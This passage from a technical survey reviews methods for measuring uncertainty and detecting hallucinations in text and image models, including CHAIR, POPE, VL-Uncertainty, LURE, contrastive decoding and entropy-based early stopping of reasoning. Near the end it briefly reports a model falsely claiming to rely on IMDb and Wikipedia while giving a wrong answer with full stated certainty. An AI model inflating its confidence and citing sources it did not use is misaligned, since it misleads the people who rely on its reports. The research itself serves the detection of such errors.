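On medical questions, the trained confidence of Qwen3.5 9B correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). The confidence was far too high on many questions where the model consistently chose the same wrong option. It also never fell below 25%, the accuracy of a blind guess, although the model's real accuracy on many questions was lower. In arithmetic, accuracy had the higher correlation, at 0.99 compared with 0.84 for consistency.

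Yax and colleagues attribute the difference to distance from the training data. The arithmetic test problems were similar to the training problems, while the medical test covered separate fields such as ophthalmology. When models trained on arithmetic answered science and medical questions, their confidence followed consistency rather than accuracy. Likewise, the less an individual question resembled the training questions, the closer confidence was to consistency and the further it was from accuracy. Confidence also began to track consistency early in training and accuracy later.

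Their explanation is that a model can estimate how consistent its answers to any question would be, but needs examples to learn where it is wrong. Kossen and colleagues suggested something similar about accuracy probes, which may learn which subjects a model is good at. If so, confidence training can catch errors the model makes consistently on topics like those in the training data, but on other topics it provides much the same information as sampling, with less computation. A developer who wants to catch confident errors about drug doses should therefore train on questions about drug doses.

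The study used small models that answered without a chain of thought, and it did not test RLCR or the other rewards. RLCR's better calibration on new tasks could come from consistency alone, or its written analysis could also help. Telling these apart would require measuring an RLCR-trained model's confidence on errors it repeats.

### How often commercial models decline

The size of the problem in commercial models is easier to judge from the questions they don't answer correctly, because on each of these the model either gave a wrong answer or declined to answer. The SimpleQA results that Kalai and colleagues published in 2026 imply that Gemini 3 Pro gave a wrong answer to about 97% of these questions, compared with about 92% for Grok 4, 86% for GPT-5 and 48% for Claude Opus 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro answered the most questions correctly but was the least likely to decline the others, so greater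 knowledge does not by itself make a model more likely to abstain.

Models from one developer can differ just as much. On the same measure, OpenAI's o4-mini scores 99% and GPT-5-thinking-mini scores 33%. The scores alone don't show that a three-valued reward or a calibration reward caused such differences, since other training data or instructions could have the same effect. All six models date from 2025, and their successors may behave differently. The measure also has to be read alongside accuracy, because a model that declined every question, as Granite learned to do, would get a perfect score of 0%.

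## Uncertainty and hallucination in models that read images

A model that answers questions about a picture draws on both the picture and the habits it learned from text, and it can follow those habits even when the picture contradicts them. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models through Visual Contrastive Decoding* (Leng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a photograph of a black banana among other fruit. As the researchers added noise to the image, the probability of "black" fell and the model favoured "yellow" and "green", the usual colours of bananas in text.

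This makes a low uncertainty score harder to interpret. Suppose a model describing a laid table gives "fork" a probability of 0.95 and one alternative 0.05, for a token entropy of 0.20 nats. The entropy could be this low because the image clearly shows a fork, or because the model has learned that forks go with plates, even though the image contains no fork.

The usual design encourages such habits. An image encoder turns the picture into visual tokens, which a language model reads along with the question. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (Bendre, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) points out that the image enters only at the input and that a component trained on text writes the answer.

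### Object hallucination, CHAIR and POPE

Object hallucination means naming an object that is not in the image. It is a kind of intrinsic hallucination, and researchers can measure it automatically if they have a list of the objects in each image.

CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), which Rohrbach and colleagues introduced in 2018, compares the objects in a caption with such a list. Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, give its two versions:

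$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{hallucinated objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions with a hallucinated object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one caption mentions a sandwich, a plate, a chair and a fork, and only the fork is absent from the image. A second caption correctly mentions a dog and a ball. One of the six objects is hallucinated, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 17%. One of the two captions contains a hallucination, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50%. Neither version penalises omissions, so a caption that mentions only the plate gets a perfect score. CHAIR also covers only the 80 types of object labelled in COCO, a large collection of photographs, so it misses any other invented object.

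POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), from 2023, tests models with yes-or-no questions, such as whether there is a fork in the image. Half the questions are about objects that are present. The other half are about absent objects, which are chosen at random, from the most common objects, or from objects that often appear alongside those in the picture. Models do worst on the last kind, which suggests that learned associations cause many of the errors.

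Both tests were still in common use in 2026, along with AMBER, which also covers objects' attributes and the relations between them. *CONCOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows how POPE-style accuracy can mislead. The SID method raised a model's accuracy from 83.1% to 84.7%, but the model also claimed to see absent objects more often (8.9% of the time, up from 8.1%). The AvisC method cut these false claims to 7.0% but reached only 84.5% accuracy. SID scored higher because it made the model say "yes" more often, both when the object was there and when it wasn't.

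### VL-Uncertainty step by step

Zhang, Zhang and Zheng (2024), in *VL-Uncertainty*, adapt semantic entropy to images. Their method changes the image and the question slightly before each new answer:

1. The model answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer to be checked.
2. The software makes five copies of the image, each more blurred than the last.
3. A small language model rephrases the question five times without changing its meaning, at rising temperatures so that the wording drifts further each time.
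4. The software pairs the least blurred image with the mildest rephrasing, and so on up to the most altered pair. The model answers each pair once.
5. A language model groups the five answers by meaning, and the software computes the entropy of the groups.
6. If the entropy is above 1, the software flags the original answer.

With natural logarithms, five answers split into groups of two, two and one have an entropy of 1.05, so the software flags the answer. Groups of three, one and one have an entropy of 0.95, so it doesn't. The software can never flag the answer to a yes-or-no question, because the most even split of five answers into two groups has an entropy of only 0.67.

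Altering the input can reveal doubt that resampling misses. If an answer has a probability of 0.95, five samples will all agree 77% of the time. Resampling doesn't change that probability, but blurring the image can, and the model may then switch to another answer if the visual evidence for the first was weak. Zhang and colleagues compare this to a short-sighted person taking off their glasses. If the person still recognises an object, they were probably sure of it. The alterations have to preserve the meaning, because a model should change its answer if cropping removes the object in question.

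However, blurring should not change an answer that comes from learned associations rather than the image. If a model calls the black banana yellow, blurring the image makes "yellow" even more likely, so the five answers agree and the entropy is zero. Blurring could also cause false alarms about fine detail, since a model that correctly reads small print on a label may give different answers once the print is illegible.

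Zhang and colleagues tested ten open models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The table gives the share of answers that each method correctly classified as hallucinated or not, averaged over the ten models.

| Question set | Format | Questions | Semantic entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-Vet | Open-ended | 218 | 65% | 72% |
| LLaVA-Bench | Open-ended | 60 | 62% | 72% |
| MMMU (college subjects) | Multiple choice | 825 | 54% | 58% |
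| ScienceQA (school science) | Multiple choice | 2,017 | 73% | 75% |

The gains are largest on the two smallest sets, and they may be overstated. With LLaVA-1.5 7B on MM-Vet, the method classified 82% of answers correctly with the chosen blur levels but only 74% to 76% with three other ranges. Replacing the rephrasing model with a larger one lowered accuracy to 73%, about the same as semantic entropy. These comparisons used the same questions as the main result, so the settings may be partly fitted to those questions. Accuracy at a fixed threshold is also a weaker measure than AUROC, because if a model gets 75% of the questions wrong, flagging every answer as wrong is 75% accurate.

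Checking an answer took two to five seconds on two high-end graphics processors. Zhang and colleagues chose this check over prompting the models for a confidence rating because the models usually rated their answers as certain to be correct, even when they were hallucinating.

### Blurred photographs and ambiguous questions

A later comparison, *VLM-UQBench* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), is less favourable. It used photographs taken by blind people and the questions they asked about them, which annotators had labelled with the reasons people disagreed about the answers. The researchers selected about 150 examples each of unclear images, unclear questions and unclear combinations, such as a question that could refer to several things in the picture. The AUROCs below measure how well uncertainty scores separate these unclear examples from clear ones, not how well they detect wrong answers.

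| Score | Qwen2.5-VL 7B: image | Question | Combination | Gemini 3.8 Flash: image | Question | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| VL-Uncertainty | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| Semantic entropy, sampled as in VL-Uncertainty | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Sequence probability | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.82 | – | – | – |

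VL-Uncertainty never beat semantic entropy computed with the same sampler, so altering the input gave no benefit here. With Gemini, its performance on unclear images was close to chance, perhaps because slightly blurring an already blurred photograph makes no difference. On Qwen, sequence probability did about as well as the best version of semantic entropy without requiring extra answers, so it is a sensible baseline for images too.

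When a photograph shows a full shelf and the question is "What is this?", several answers are right, so high entropy need not mean a hallucination. The best response may be to ask for a clearer question. A blurred photograph can also raise entropy but calls for a new picture, and a single uncertainty score does not distinguish the two cases.

Wang and colleagues also altered clear images and questions to see whether uncertainty rose most where the model began to make mistakes, but they found only a weak link. Some scores that seemed to detect unclear inputs may also have reflected answer length, the same problem Agnimo and colleagues found with text.

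These images were everyday photographs and synthetic scenes, so the results may not carry over to medicine. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (2026) concludes that no single detection method works well in every clinical setting, but considers uncertainty scores the easiest to automate because they need no reference answer during use. *Deterministic Hallucination Detection in Medical VQA via Confidence-Evidence Bayesian Gain* (2026) proposes a score that needs only three runs of the model. In that paper's setup, semantic entropy and VASE, a variant that compares answers to the original and altered images, need at least 20 sampled answers. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination across 5 Modalities* (2026) includes heart traces and pathology slides in its 1,000 questions because earlier tests covered too few kinds of image.

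### Rewriting captions with LURE

Once a detector has found a doubtful object in a caption, another model can re-examine the image and correct the caption. Zhou and colleagues' method, LURE, does this for individual nouns. They found that hallucinated objects tended to have low probabilities, appear late in the caption, and be things that often occur alongside the other objects mentioned.

The uncertainty of an object $o$ is the negative logarithm of its probability, given the image $x$ and the earlier text $s$:

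$$U(o) = -\log p(o \mid s, x)$$

Suppose a model writes a caption that mentions a plate, a handbag and a fork, and gives those words probabilities of 0.8, 0.2 and 0.95. Their uncertainty scores, which are the negative natural logs of the probabilities, are 0.22, 1.61 and 0.05. With a threshold of 1, the software replaces "handbag" with a placeholder meaning "I don't know". It also replaces any object that comes late enough in the caption, whatever its probability. A second image model, the revisor, then rewrites the caption, replacing each placeholder with an object it finds in the picture or removing the mention.

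To train the revisor, Zhou and colleagues took 5,000 images with correct captions and had GPT-3.5 add plausible objects to the captions. They replaced uncertain objects and those mentioned late in the caption with placeholders, then trained the revisor to recover the correct caption. The revisor therefore learns to remove plausible objects that aren't in the image, such as a fork beside a plate, even if the first model was confident about them.

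LURE was tested on six models from 2023. The table gives the percentage of captions with at least one hallucinated object. In greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable next token.

| Model | Original | Greedy decoding | LURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGPT-4 | 26.8 | 25.1 | 19.7 |
| InstructBLIP | 40.0 | 35.5 | 21.0 |
| LLaVA | 54.0 | 50.9 | 27.1 |
| MMGPT | 56.6 | 50.6 | 22.2 |
| LLaMA-Adapter | 58.8 | 55.9 | 35.3 |
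| mPLUG-Owl | 71.2 | 55.1 | 18.8 |

Human raters also ranked LURE's captions as the least hallucinated for all six models. But uncertainty accounts for only a small part of the improvement. On MiniGPT-4, leaving out the uncertainty step raised the hallucination rate from 19.7% to 21.2%, while leaving out position or co-occurrence raised it to more than 22%. The revisor was a version of MiniGPT-4, which had the lowest original rate, so the weaker models' captions may have improved partly because a better model revised them using the image. LURE also requires running that second model for every caption.

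### Masking and dropping parts of the image

Other methods change the input image. *Same Attention, Different Truths* (2026) hides the image regions that received the most attention when the model wrote a hallucinated word, then generates the caption again. For example, a model might mistake a dark shape on a chair for a handbag. If the word disappears once the shape is hidden, the method classes the error as visual uncertainty, and masking has already removed it. If the model still writes "handbag", the word came from learned word associations or the surrounding text, and the error needs a different remedy. This test separates two causes that token entropy can fail to distinguish, although the mask also hides any real object in the same region.

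*Enhancing Vision-Language Model Reliability with Uncertainty-Guided Dropout Decoding* (2024) uses the uncertainty of individual visual tokens to guide which ones to drop while the model writes. Dropping the wrong tokens could hide a real object, so the method can run the model once beforehand to find the relevant ones and keep them. This roughly doubles the computation for each answer. The extra run is worthwhile for LLaVA-1.5, which divides an image into 576 tokens, but InstructBLIP uses only 32 and may do better without it. The paper suggests that each token matters more when there are so few.

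### Visual contrastive decoding

The most widely studied alternative targets habit directly. Visual contrastive decoding, or VCD, which Leng and colleagues introduced, runs the model on both the clear image $v$ and a distorted copy $v'$. It then boosts words whose scores depend on the clear image:

$$s_{\text{VCD}}(w) = (1+\alpha)\,s(w \mid v) - \alpha\,s(w \mid v')$$

Here $s$ is the model's raw score for a word $w$ before it converts scores to probabilities, and $\alpha$ is a weight, usually 1. Suppose "dog" scores 2.0 on both images, while "ball" scores 1.8 on the clear one and 0.5 on the distorted one.

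| Word | Clear image | Distorted image | After VCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| ball | 1.8 | 0.5 | 3.1 |

If these are the only two words, the probability of "ball" rises from 45% to 75%.

VCD changes which word the model writes, but it gives no uncertainty score that a developer could use to flag or withhold an answer. The model's confidence still limits VCD's effect, because a plausibility rule removes every word whose original probability is less than a tenth of the highest. If the model gives "fork" a probability of 0.95 out of habit, every other word falls below the 0.095 cutoff, so the model writes "fork" even if the image shows no fork.

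Leng and colleagues reported higher POPE accuracy for all three models they tested. Their precision and recall figures imply the following changes on the test that used COCO images and the hardest kind of absent object.

| Model | Accuracy | "Yes" when the object is present | "Yes" when it is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 79% → 81% | 73% → 83% | 15% → 22% |
| Qwen-VL | 82% → 84% | 73% → 82% | 8% → 14% |
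| InstructBLIP | 76% → 80% | 79% → 79% | 27% → 20% |

VCD reduced hallucination in InstructBLIP. With VCD, the other two models reported absent objects more often, and their accuracy rose only because they also correctly identified more of the objects that were present.

*The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) had already argued that such gains are misleading, and Bendre and colleagues tested the claim further. On POPE, VCD pushed 96.5% of LLaVA-1.5's hallucinated "yes" answers further towards "yes". They also added the same constant, which contains no information about the image, to the model's preference for "yes" on every question. This gave 86.9% accuracy, better than VCD and two related methods.

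They also measured the percentage of captions with a hallucinated object:

| Method | LLaVA-1.5 7B | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | InternVL3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 57.4 | 31.2 | 33.5 |
| VCD | 57.2 | 28.8 | 33.5 |
| Plausibility rule alone | 53.4 | 23.5 | 29.7 |
| Greedy decoding | 50.0 | 22.8 | 29.4 |

Greedy decoding did best on every model, and the plausibility rule did better without VCD's adjustment than with it. So when VCD is compared only with random sampling, its gains may come from making the model's choices less random.

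The adjustment fails when distortion lowers the wrong word's score more than the right one's, which can happen. If a picture shows a ball but no dog, and noise lowers the score for "ball" from 1.8 to 1.5 and the score for "dog" from 2.0 to 1.0, VCD raises "ball" to 2.1 and "dog" to 3.0. Chen and colleagues measured how often this happens on 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the objects in a picture. On LLaVA-1.5 7B, VCD favoured the true object on only 41.6% of questions, and accuracy fell from 71.1% to 69.2%. Tripling the weight lowered accuracy to 63.3%.

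Other ways of building the comparison may work better. AvisC, which alters the model's internal representation of the image, favoured the true object on 98.3% of the same questions and raised accuracy to 83.1%. SID raised it to 81.5%, although Bendre and colleagues found that SID's adjustments were almost unrelated to whether an answer was hallucinated. The two experiments used different tasks. Chen and colleagues also compared the methods with random sampling, so greedy decoding might explain some of the gain. *ClearSight* (2025) reports that VCD takes much longer to run because it also processes the distorted image, and that subtracting language habits makes the text less coherent.

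The model does seem to contain the information needed to correct these errors. Bendre and colleagues found that probes trained on LLaVA-1.5's hidden states could often detect whether an object was present from the eighth layer onwards, even among questions that the model had answered "yes". VCD loses most of this information because the hidden states for the distorted image also contain it, so the subtraction largely cancels it. A probe could use it directly to flag confident object hallucinations, though this result comes from one model and one set of questions.

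## Uncertainty before, during and after a chain of thought

Most of the scores described so far apply to answers that a model writes straight away. When a model reasons first, software can measure the model's uncertainty in an answer given before the reasoning, in trial answers during it, and in the final answer. A problem from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, shows how these measurements differ. Martha invites two families of six and three families of four to a party. Eight people are ill, and a quarter of that number have other plans. Of the 24 people she invited, 8 + 2 = 10 stay away, so 14 come.

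### Deciding whether to reason

Reasoning uses extra tokens, and many questions don't need it. Some recent models, such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Alibaba's Qwen3, let users turn reasoning on and off or set its length, but users have to guess which questions are hard. Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) tested whether confidence scores can be used to decide when to turn reasoning on, in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?* The model first answers directly. If its confidence falls below a threshold, the software runs the question again with reasoning on. On the party problem, the direct answer was 25, and the answer with reasoning was 14.

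The comparison covered P(True), stated confidence and two scores based on token probabilities: margin and perplexity. Margin is the gap in probability between the two most likely tokens. Perplexity is 1 divided by the length-normalised probability, so a higher perplexity means less confidence.

The test used about 10,000 questions on common sense, general knowledge, mathematics, science and looser kinds of reasoning. For each score, Lewis-Lim and colleagues used 10% of the questions to find the threshold that required the least reasoning while keeping accuracy within one percentage point of always reasoning. They then applied that threshold to the remaining questions, and repeated the procedure with 100 different splits. The table gives the results for the best score on each model. The perfect gate is hypothetical and triggers reasoning only when the direct answer is wrong.

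| | GPT-OSS-20B | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, never reasoning | 54.1% | 67.8% | 57.8% |
| Accuracy, always reasoning | 79.9% | 83.8% | 79.1% |
| Best score | Margin | P(True) | P(True) |
| Accuracy with that score | 79.1% | 82.8% | 78.4% |
| Questions that triggered reasoning | 68% | 74% | 91% |
| Tokens saved per question | 65 | 171 | 87 |
| Tokens saved by never reasoning | 483 | 879 | 1,265 |
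| Tokens saved by a perfect gate | 187 | 447 | 564 |

The scores picked out questions that needed reasoning. GPT-OSS-20B was 79% accurate when the scores determined which 68% of the questions it reasoned about, but would have been about 72% accurate if those questions had been chosen at random. Skipping the reasoning on the other 32% saved only 13% of the reasoning tokens, probably because the model would have reasoned only briefly about questions that were easy for it.

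No score worked well on every model. With P(True), GPT-OSS-20B still had to reason on 96% of questions. With the margin or perplexity, both Qwen3 models had to reason on all of them. Stated confidence saved almost no reasoning on any model. A developer therefore has to test several scores on their own model before relying on one.

The number of tokens saved also depended on the task. On general knowledge, common-sense questions and story puzzles, the two larger models could use 30% to 50% fewer tokens and still be as accurate as when they always reasoned. These figures are optimistic, because Lewis-Lim and colleagues set the thresholds after seeing the scores for every question. Few tokens could be saved on school mathematics, because most direct answers were wrong. On graduate-level science questions, a perfect gate would have saved more, but the scores were poor at distinguishing right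 direct answers from wrong ones.

A confident wrong answer passes through this kind of gate without reasoning. At the most accurate thresholds, the software kept a wrong direct answer that reasoning would have corrected on only about 1.3% of questions. The cautious thresholds that kept this rate low also triggered reasoning on 27% to 51% of questions, depending on the model, even though the direct answer was already right. For example, a model correctly answered that a used glass goes in the dishwasher, but its P(True) was only 0.59, so the software made it reason anyway. Accepting more direct answers would save more tokens but let more confident errors through.

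An earlier method, Active Prompting (Diao, Wang and colleagues, 2023), uses the model's uncertainty to choose the worked examples in a chain-of-thought prompt. It chooses them once for a whole task, whereas a confidence gate makes a separate decision for every question.

### Stopping when the answer settles

A model often continues reasoning after it has reached its final answer. Liu and Wang (2025), in *Answer Convergence as a Signal for Early Stopping in Reasoning*, found that models working on mathematics problems typically settle on their answer after 60% of the steps. Software can look for this point by asking for trial answers:

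1. The model writes a step of reasoning.
2. The software pauses it and adds a phrase such as "The answer is".
3. The model gives a trial answer, and the software computes its entropy.
4. If the entropy is low enough, the software returns the trial answer. Otherwise, it deletes the trial answer and the model writes another step.

Laaouach's *HALT-CoT* starts with a list of candidate answers. After each reasoning step, the software rescales the model's probabilities for the candidates so that they sum to 1, then computes their entropy in bits (1 bit is about 0.69 nats). It stops the reasoning when the entropy falls below a threshold. Laaouach suggests thresholds of 0.5 to 0.7 bits for numerical answers, 0.7 for multiple choice and 0.8 for yes-or-no questions. On a yes-or-no question, the entropy falls below 0.8 bits once one answer has a probability above about 76%. The software can also wait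 until the entropy has been low for several steps in a row before stopping.

The table applies this rule to the party problem, with invented probabilities and a threshold of 0.6 bits. In the last row, the model misreads "a quarter of that number" as a quarter of the 24 people invited.

| Reasoning so far | 10 | 14 | 16 | 25 | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1.92 |
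| 24 people were invited | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 1.85 |
| 8 are ill, and a quarter of 8 is 2 | 0.02 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| 8 are ill, and a quarter of 24 is 6 | 0.95 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.33 |

The software stops at 14 if the model reads the phrase correctly and at 10 if it misreads it, with exactly the same entropy in both cases. The model chose a reading before it gave the trial answer, so the trial answer's probabilities no longer reflect any doubt about what the phrase means.

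Stopping a chain of thought early doesn't lower accuracy if further reasoning wouldn't change the answer, even when that answer is wrong. *HALT-CoT* reports that early stopping reduced five models' token use by 15% to 30% on school mathematics and common-sense questions, with accuracy within 0.4 percentage points of full reasoning.

In *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Xu, He and colleagues (2026) tracked the entropy of trial answers on 100 problems in mathematics, coding, science and logic. Entropy typically stayed high for a while and then fell abruptly. Trial answers were right less than 20% of the time before the fall and more than 60% of the time after it. The fall came about a third of the way through the reasoning on easy problems and just over halfway through on hard ones. They lined up the traces at their steepest fall before averaging them, which would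 by itself make the average look abrupt, but they report the same pattern in individual traces.

One low reading may be a fluke, so they combine the evidence from several steps with a method called CUSUM (cumulative sum). From example traces, they estimate how common each entropy value is before the fall, $f_0$, and after it, $f_1$. The software then keeps a running total that can't drop below zero:

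$$S_i = \max\left(0,\ S_{i-1} + \log\frac{f_1(H_i)}{f_0(H_i)}\right)$$

The software stops the reasoning when the total reaches a threshold $h$. If a low reading is four times as common after the entropy falls as before, each one adds $\log 4$, or 1.39, so three in a row are enough to reach a threshold of 4. In theory, if the entropy never fell, the software would run for an average of at least $e^4$, or about 55, steps before stopping by mistake. The threshold limits how often the software stops too soon, but not how often the settled answer is wrong.

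Xu and colleagues compared CUSUM with two earlier stopping rules on competition mathematics and graduate-level science. DEER stops at the first trial answer with high enough confidence, and Dynasor stops when successive trial answers agree. The table gives accuracy, with the share of tokens saved in brackets.

| Model | Full reasoning | DEER | Dynasor | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 45.0% | 40.0% (15%) | 36.4% (11%) | 44.4% (16%) |
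| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 74.3% | 72.3% (4%) | 70.9% (6%) | 73.3% (6%) |
| Qwen3-14B | 73.7% | 67.1% (10%) | 68.8% (11%) | 71.5% (11%) |

On average, CUSUM saved about 10% of the tokens and lost 1.3 percentage points of accuracy, compared with 4.6 for DEER and 5.6 for Dynasor. Xu and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and might have tuned them less carefully, but CUSUM still did better on one set of competition problems when they varied the settings of all three. The savings are smaller than those in *HALT-CoT*, perhaps because models settle on an answer later when problems are harder. Generating trial answers takes time, but in one test CUSUM cut the running time from 504 to 419 seconds.

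Other methods look for the same point without generating a whole trial answer. *EAT* (Wang, McInerney and colleagues, 2025) inserts the marker that ends the reasoning and measures the entropy of the next token. It stops the reasoning once this entropy levels off, which saved 12% to 22% of tokens on mathematics problems without lowering accuracy. A second, smaller model can compute the entropy, so the method also works on commercial models whose token probabilities aren't available. In one test, a local model with 4 billion parameters supplied the entropy used to determine when to stop Anthropic's Claude 3.7.

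*Stop When Further Reasoning Won't Help* (2026) uses the entropy of the model's attention weights, which dropped sharply when the model first reached a correct answer. The experiment included only problems that the model eventually got right (274 in total), so it doesn't show whether the entropy also drops when the model settles on a wrong answer.

A rule that monitored the reasoning text instead of a trial answer did worse. Quamar and Areeb's *Logit–Entropy Adaptive Stopping Heuristic for Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* stops the reasoning when the token entropy and the gap between the two highest-scoring tokens both level off. On 300 school mathematics problems, this kept only about 85% of the accuracy of full reasoning. Many wordings are possible at most points in a chain of thought, so these signals may be poor indicators of whether the answer has settled.

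### Accepting the first attempt

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, also use the entropy of the text, but they average it over a complete attempt. The model can work on a problem for up to four rounds of 8,192 tokens each, refining its answer each time. After the first round, the software computes the average entropy of the $T$ tokens the model has written:

$$H_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t$$

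If this average is at or below a threshold, the software returns the first answer. Otherwise, the model continues with the remaining rounds. The simplest threshold is the average entropy of correct answers in a small set of examples. Sharma and Chopra consider five to ten examples enough.

The right threshold differs greatly between models. These are the average entropies, in bits, on 30 competition problems from AIME 2024:

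| Model | Right answers (the threshold) | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 0.24 | 0.45 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.47 | 0.71 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.72 | 0.99 |

With the threshold for GPT-OSS-120B, the software would accept a typical wrong answer from Qwen3-30B and reject a typical right answer from GPT-OSS-20B. The threshold also depends on the questions. On graduate-level science, the average for Qwen3-30B's right answers rose to 0.40, close to its average for wrong answers on AIME.

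Across three models and three sets of questions, 88% to 100% of the answers below the threshold were right. Sharma and Chopra report token savings of 25% to 50% with no loss of accuracy, but their figures are inconsistent. For the same threshold on AIME 2024, one table shows savings of 43% for Qwen3-30B and another shows 24%. The second table also shows a two-percentage-point loss of accuracy for GPT-OSS-20B, while the first shows none.

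The larger savings figures on AIME all correspond to whole numbers of problems out of 30. For example, 43.3% is 13 out of 30. So they may be the share of problems on which the software stopped early rather than the share of tokens it saved. If all four rounds were equally long, stopping after one round on 13 problems would save about 33% of the tokens.

The method didn't work on Llama 3.3 70B, an older model without the reinforcement learning used to produce reasoning models. Its average entropy was 0.242 for right answers and 0.255 for wrong ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Sharma and Chopra conclude that the signal comes from this training. That is plausible, but the models differ in many other ways, and a stronger test would compare the same model before and after the training.

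Developers can also use uncertainty to stop weak traces within a vote or to intervene at a faulty step.

### Why the final answer looks certain

Suppose the model has finished reasoning about the party and written "24 − 10 = 14, so the answer is". The next token will almost certainly be 14. If the model misread the problem and wrote "24 − 14 = 10, so the answer is", the next token will almost certainly be 10. At this point, the token's probability mostly measures whether the answer follows from the reasoning, even if the reasoning is wrong.

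The model's doubt has moved from the answer to the choice of reasoning. The overall probability of an answer $a$ to a question $x$ is a sum over all the traces $r$ that the model might write:

$$p(a \mid x) = \sum_r p(r \mid x)\, p(a \mid x, r)$$

Suppose the model reads the problem correctly in 70% of its traces and misreads it in the rest, and always gives a probability of 0.99 to the answer its reasoning leads to. Its overall probability of answering 14 is about 0.70. But a score based on the answer tokens of a single trace is 0.99, whether or not the model misread the problem. Sampling several traces would reveal the disagreement, unless the model misread the problem every time.

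In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) measured this effect in models that read images. In one example, a model gave a length as 3 inches when the correct answer was 2. Its confidence in the wrong answer rose as its reasoning approached that answer, and ended higher than when the model answered without reasoning.

They tested Qwen3-VL-8B without reasoning, with a prompt to reason step by step, and in a version trained to reason. The table shows the results in that order. The last three columns give the prediction–rejection ratio for the probability of the answer tokens, for the probability of "yes" when the model is asked whether its answer is correct, and for agreement among ten sampled answers.

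| Task | Accuracy | Answer tokens | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79% → 76% → 77% | 0.71 → 0.23 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.31 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.26 → 0.22 |
| General knowledge | 56% → 52% → 56% | 0.53 → 0.24 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.44 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.48 → 0.50 |
| College subjects | 38% → 46% → 57% | 0.45 → 0.12 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.41 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.43 → 0.46 |
| Visual mathematics | 64% → 70% → 80% | 0.43 → 0.22 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.56 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.68 → 0.77 |

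In visual mathematics, the model trained to reason was much more accurate, but its answer-token probabilities were almost useless for deciding which answers to withhold. Agreement became much more useful there and on college subjects. It got considerably worse on pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy either, although Welch and colleagues describe agreement as robust to reasoning.

Another experiment gives more direct evidence of the cause. For 3,900 general-knowledge questions where the reasoning mentioned the final answer, Welch and colleagues masked every mention and recomputed the probability of that answer. The answer stayed fixed, so accuracy couldn't change.

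| Reasoning the model saw | Prediction–rejection ratio |
|---|---|
| None (direct answer) | 0.50 |
| Full trace | 0.14 |
| Trace with the answer masked | 0.48 |
| Trace with as many random tokens masked | 0.21 |

Most of the damage therefore came from the answer's appearance in the reasoning. The length of the reasoning doesn't explain the damage, since longer traces tended to have lower confidence. The results were less clear for visual mathematics, where masking random tokens made the score much worse, possibly because it removed essential parts of the calculation.

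### Hallucination detectors after a chain of thought

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models* (Cheng, Su and colleagues, 2025) had found a similar problem in text. On a broad set of multiple-choice questions, step-by-step reasoning raised the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B from 55% to 77% and cut the entropy over the answer options by 87%. But the model's answer probabilities became worse at identifying its mistakes, with their AUROC falling from 0.72 to 0.64.

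Cheng and colleagues then tested eight detectors with three reasoning prompts, four models, four sets of questions or documents, and two ways of marking answers. Reasoning lowered the AUROC in 440 of the 768 combinations (57%), a general tendency with many exceptions. This count doesn't show how large the drops were.

The result also depends heavily on how the answers were marked. Reasoning made perplexity a worse detector in 41 of 48 combinations when answers were compared with a reference by wording, but in only 23 when they were compared by meaning. Reasoning prompts often add phrases such as "Based on the above steps" to the answer, and matching by wording can penalise a correct answer for these. Some of the apparent decline in detection may therefore come from the marking.

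Reasoning can also inflate a model's stated confidence. When asked about Walter Matthau's first film with a reasoning prompt, a model claimed to rely on "reliable sources such as IMDb and Wikipedia" and gave a wrong answer. Its stated certainty rose from 0.2 to 1.0. Resampling still revealed some uncertainty, because a few of the new answers named the right film, *The Kentuckian*. In these experiments, detectors that compare several answers were generally more robust than those that ask the model to judge itself.

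### Stated confidence in reasoning models

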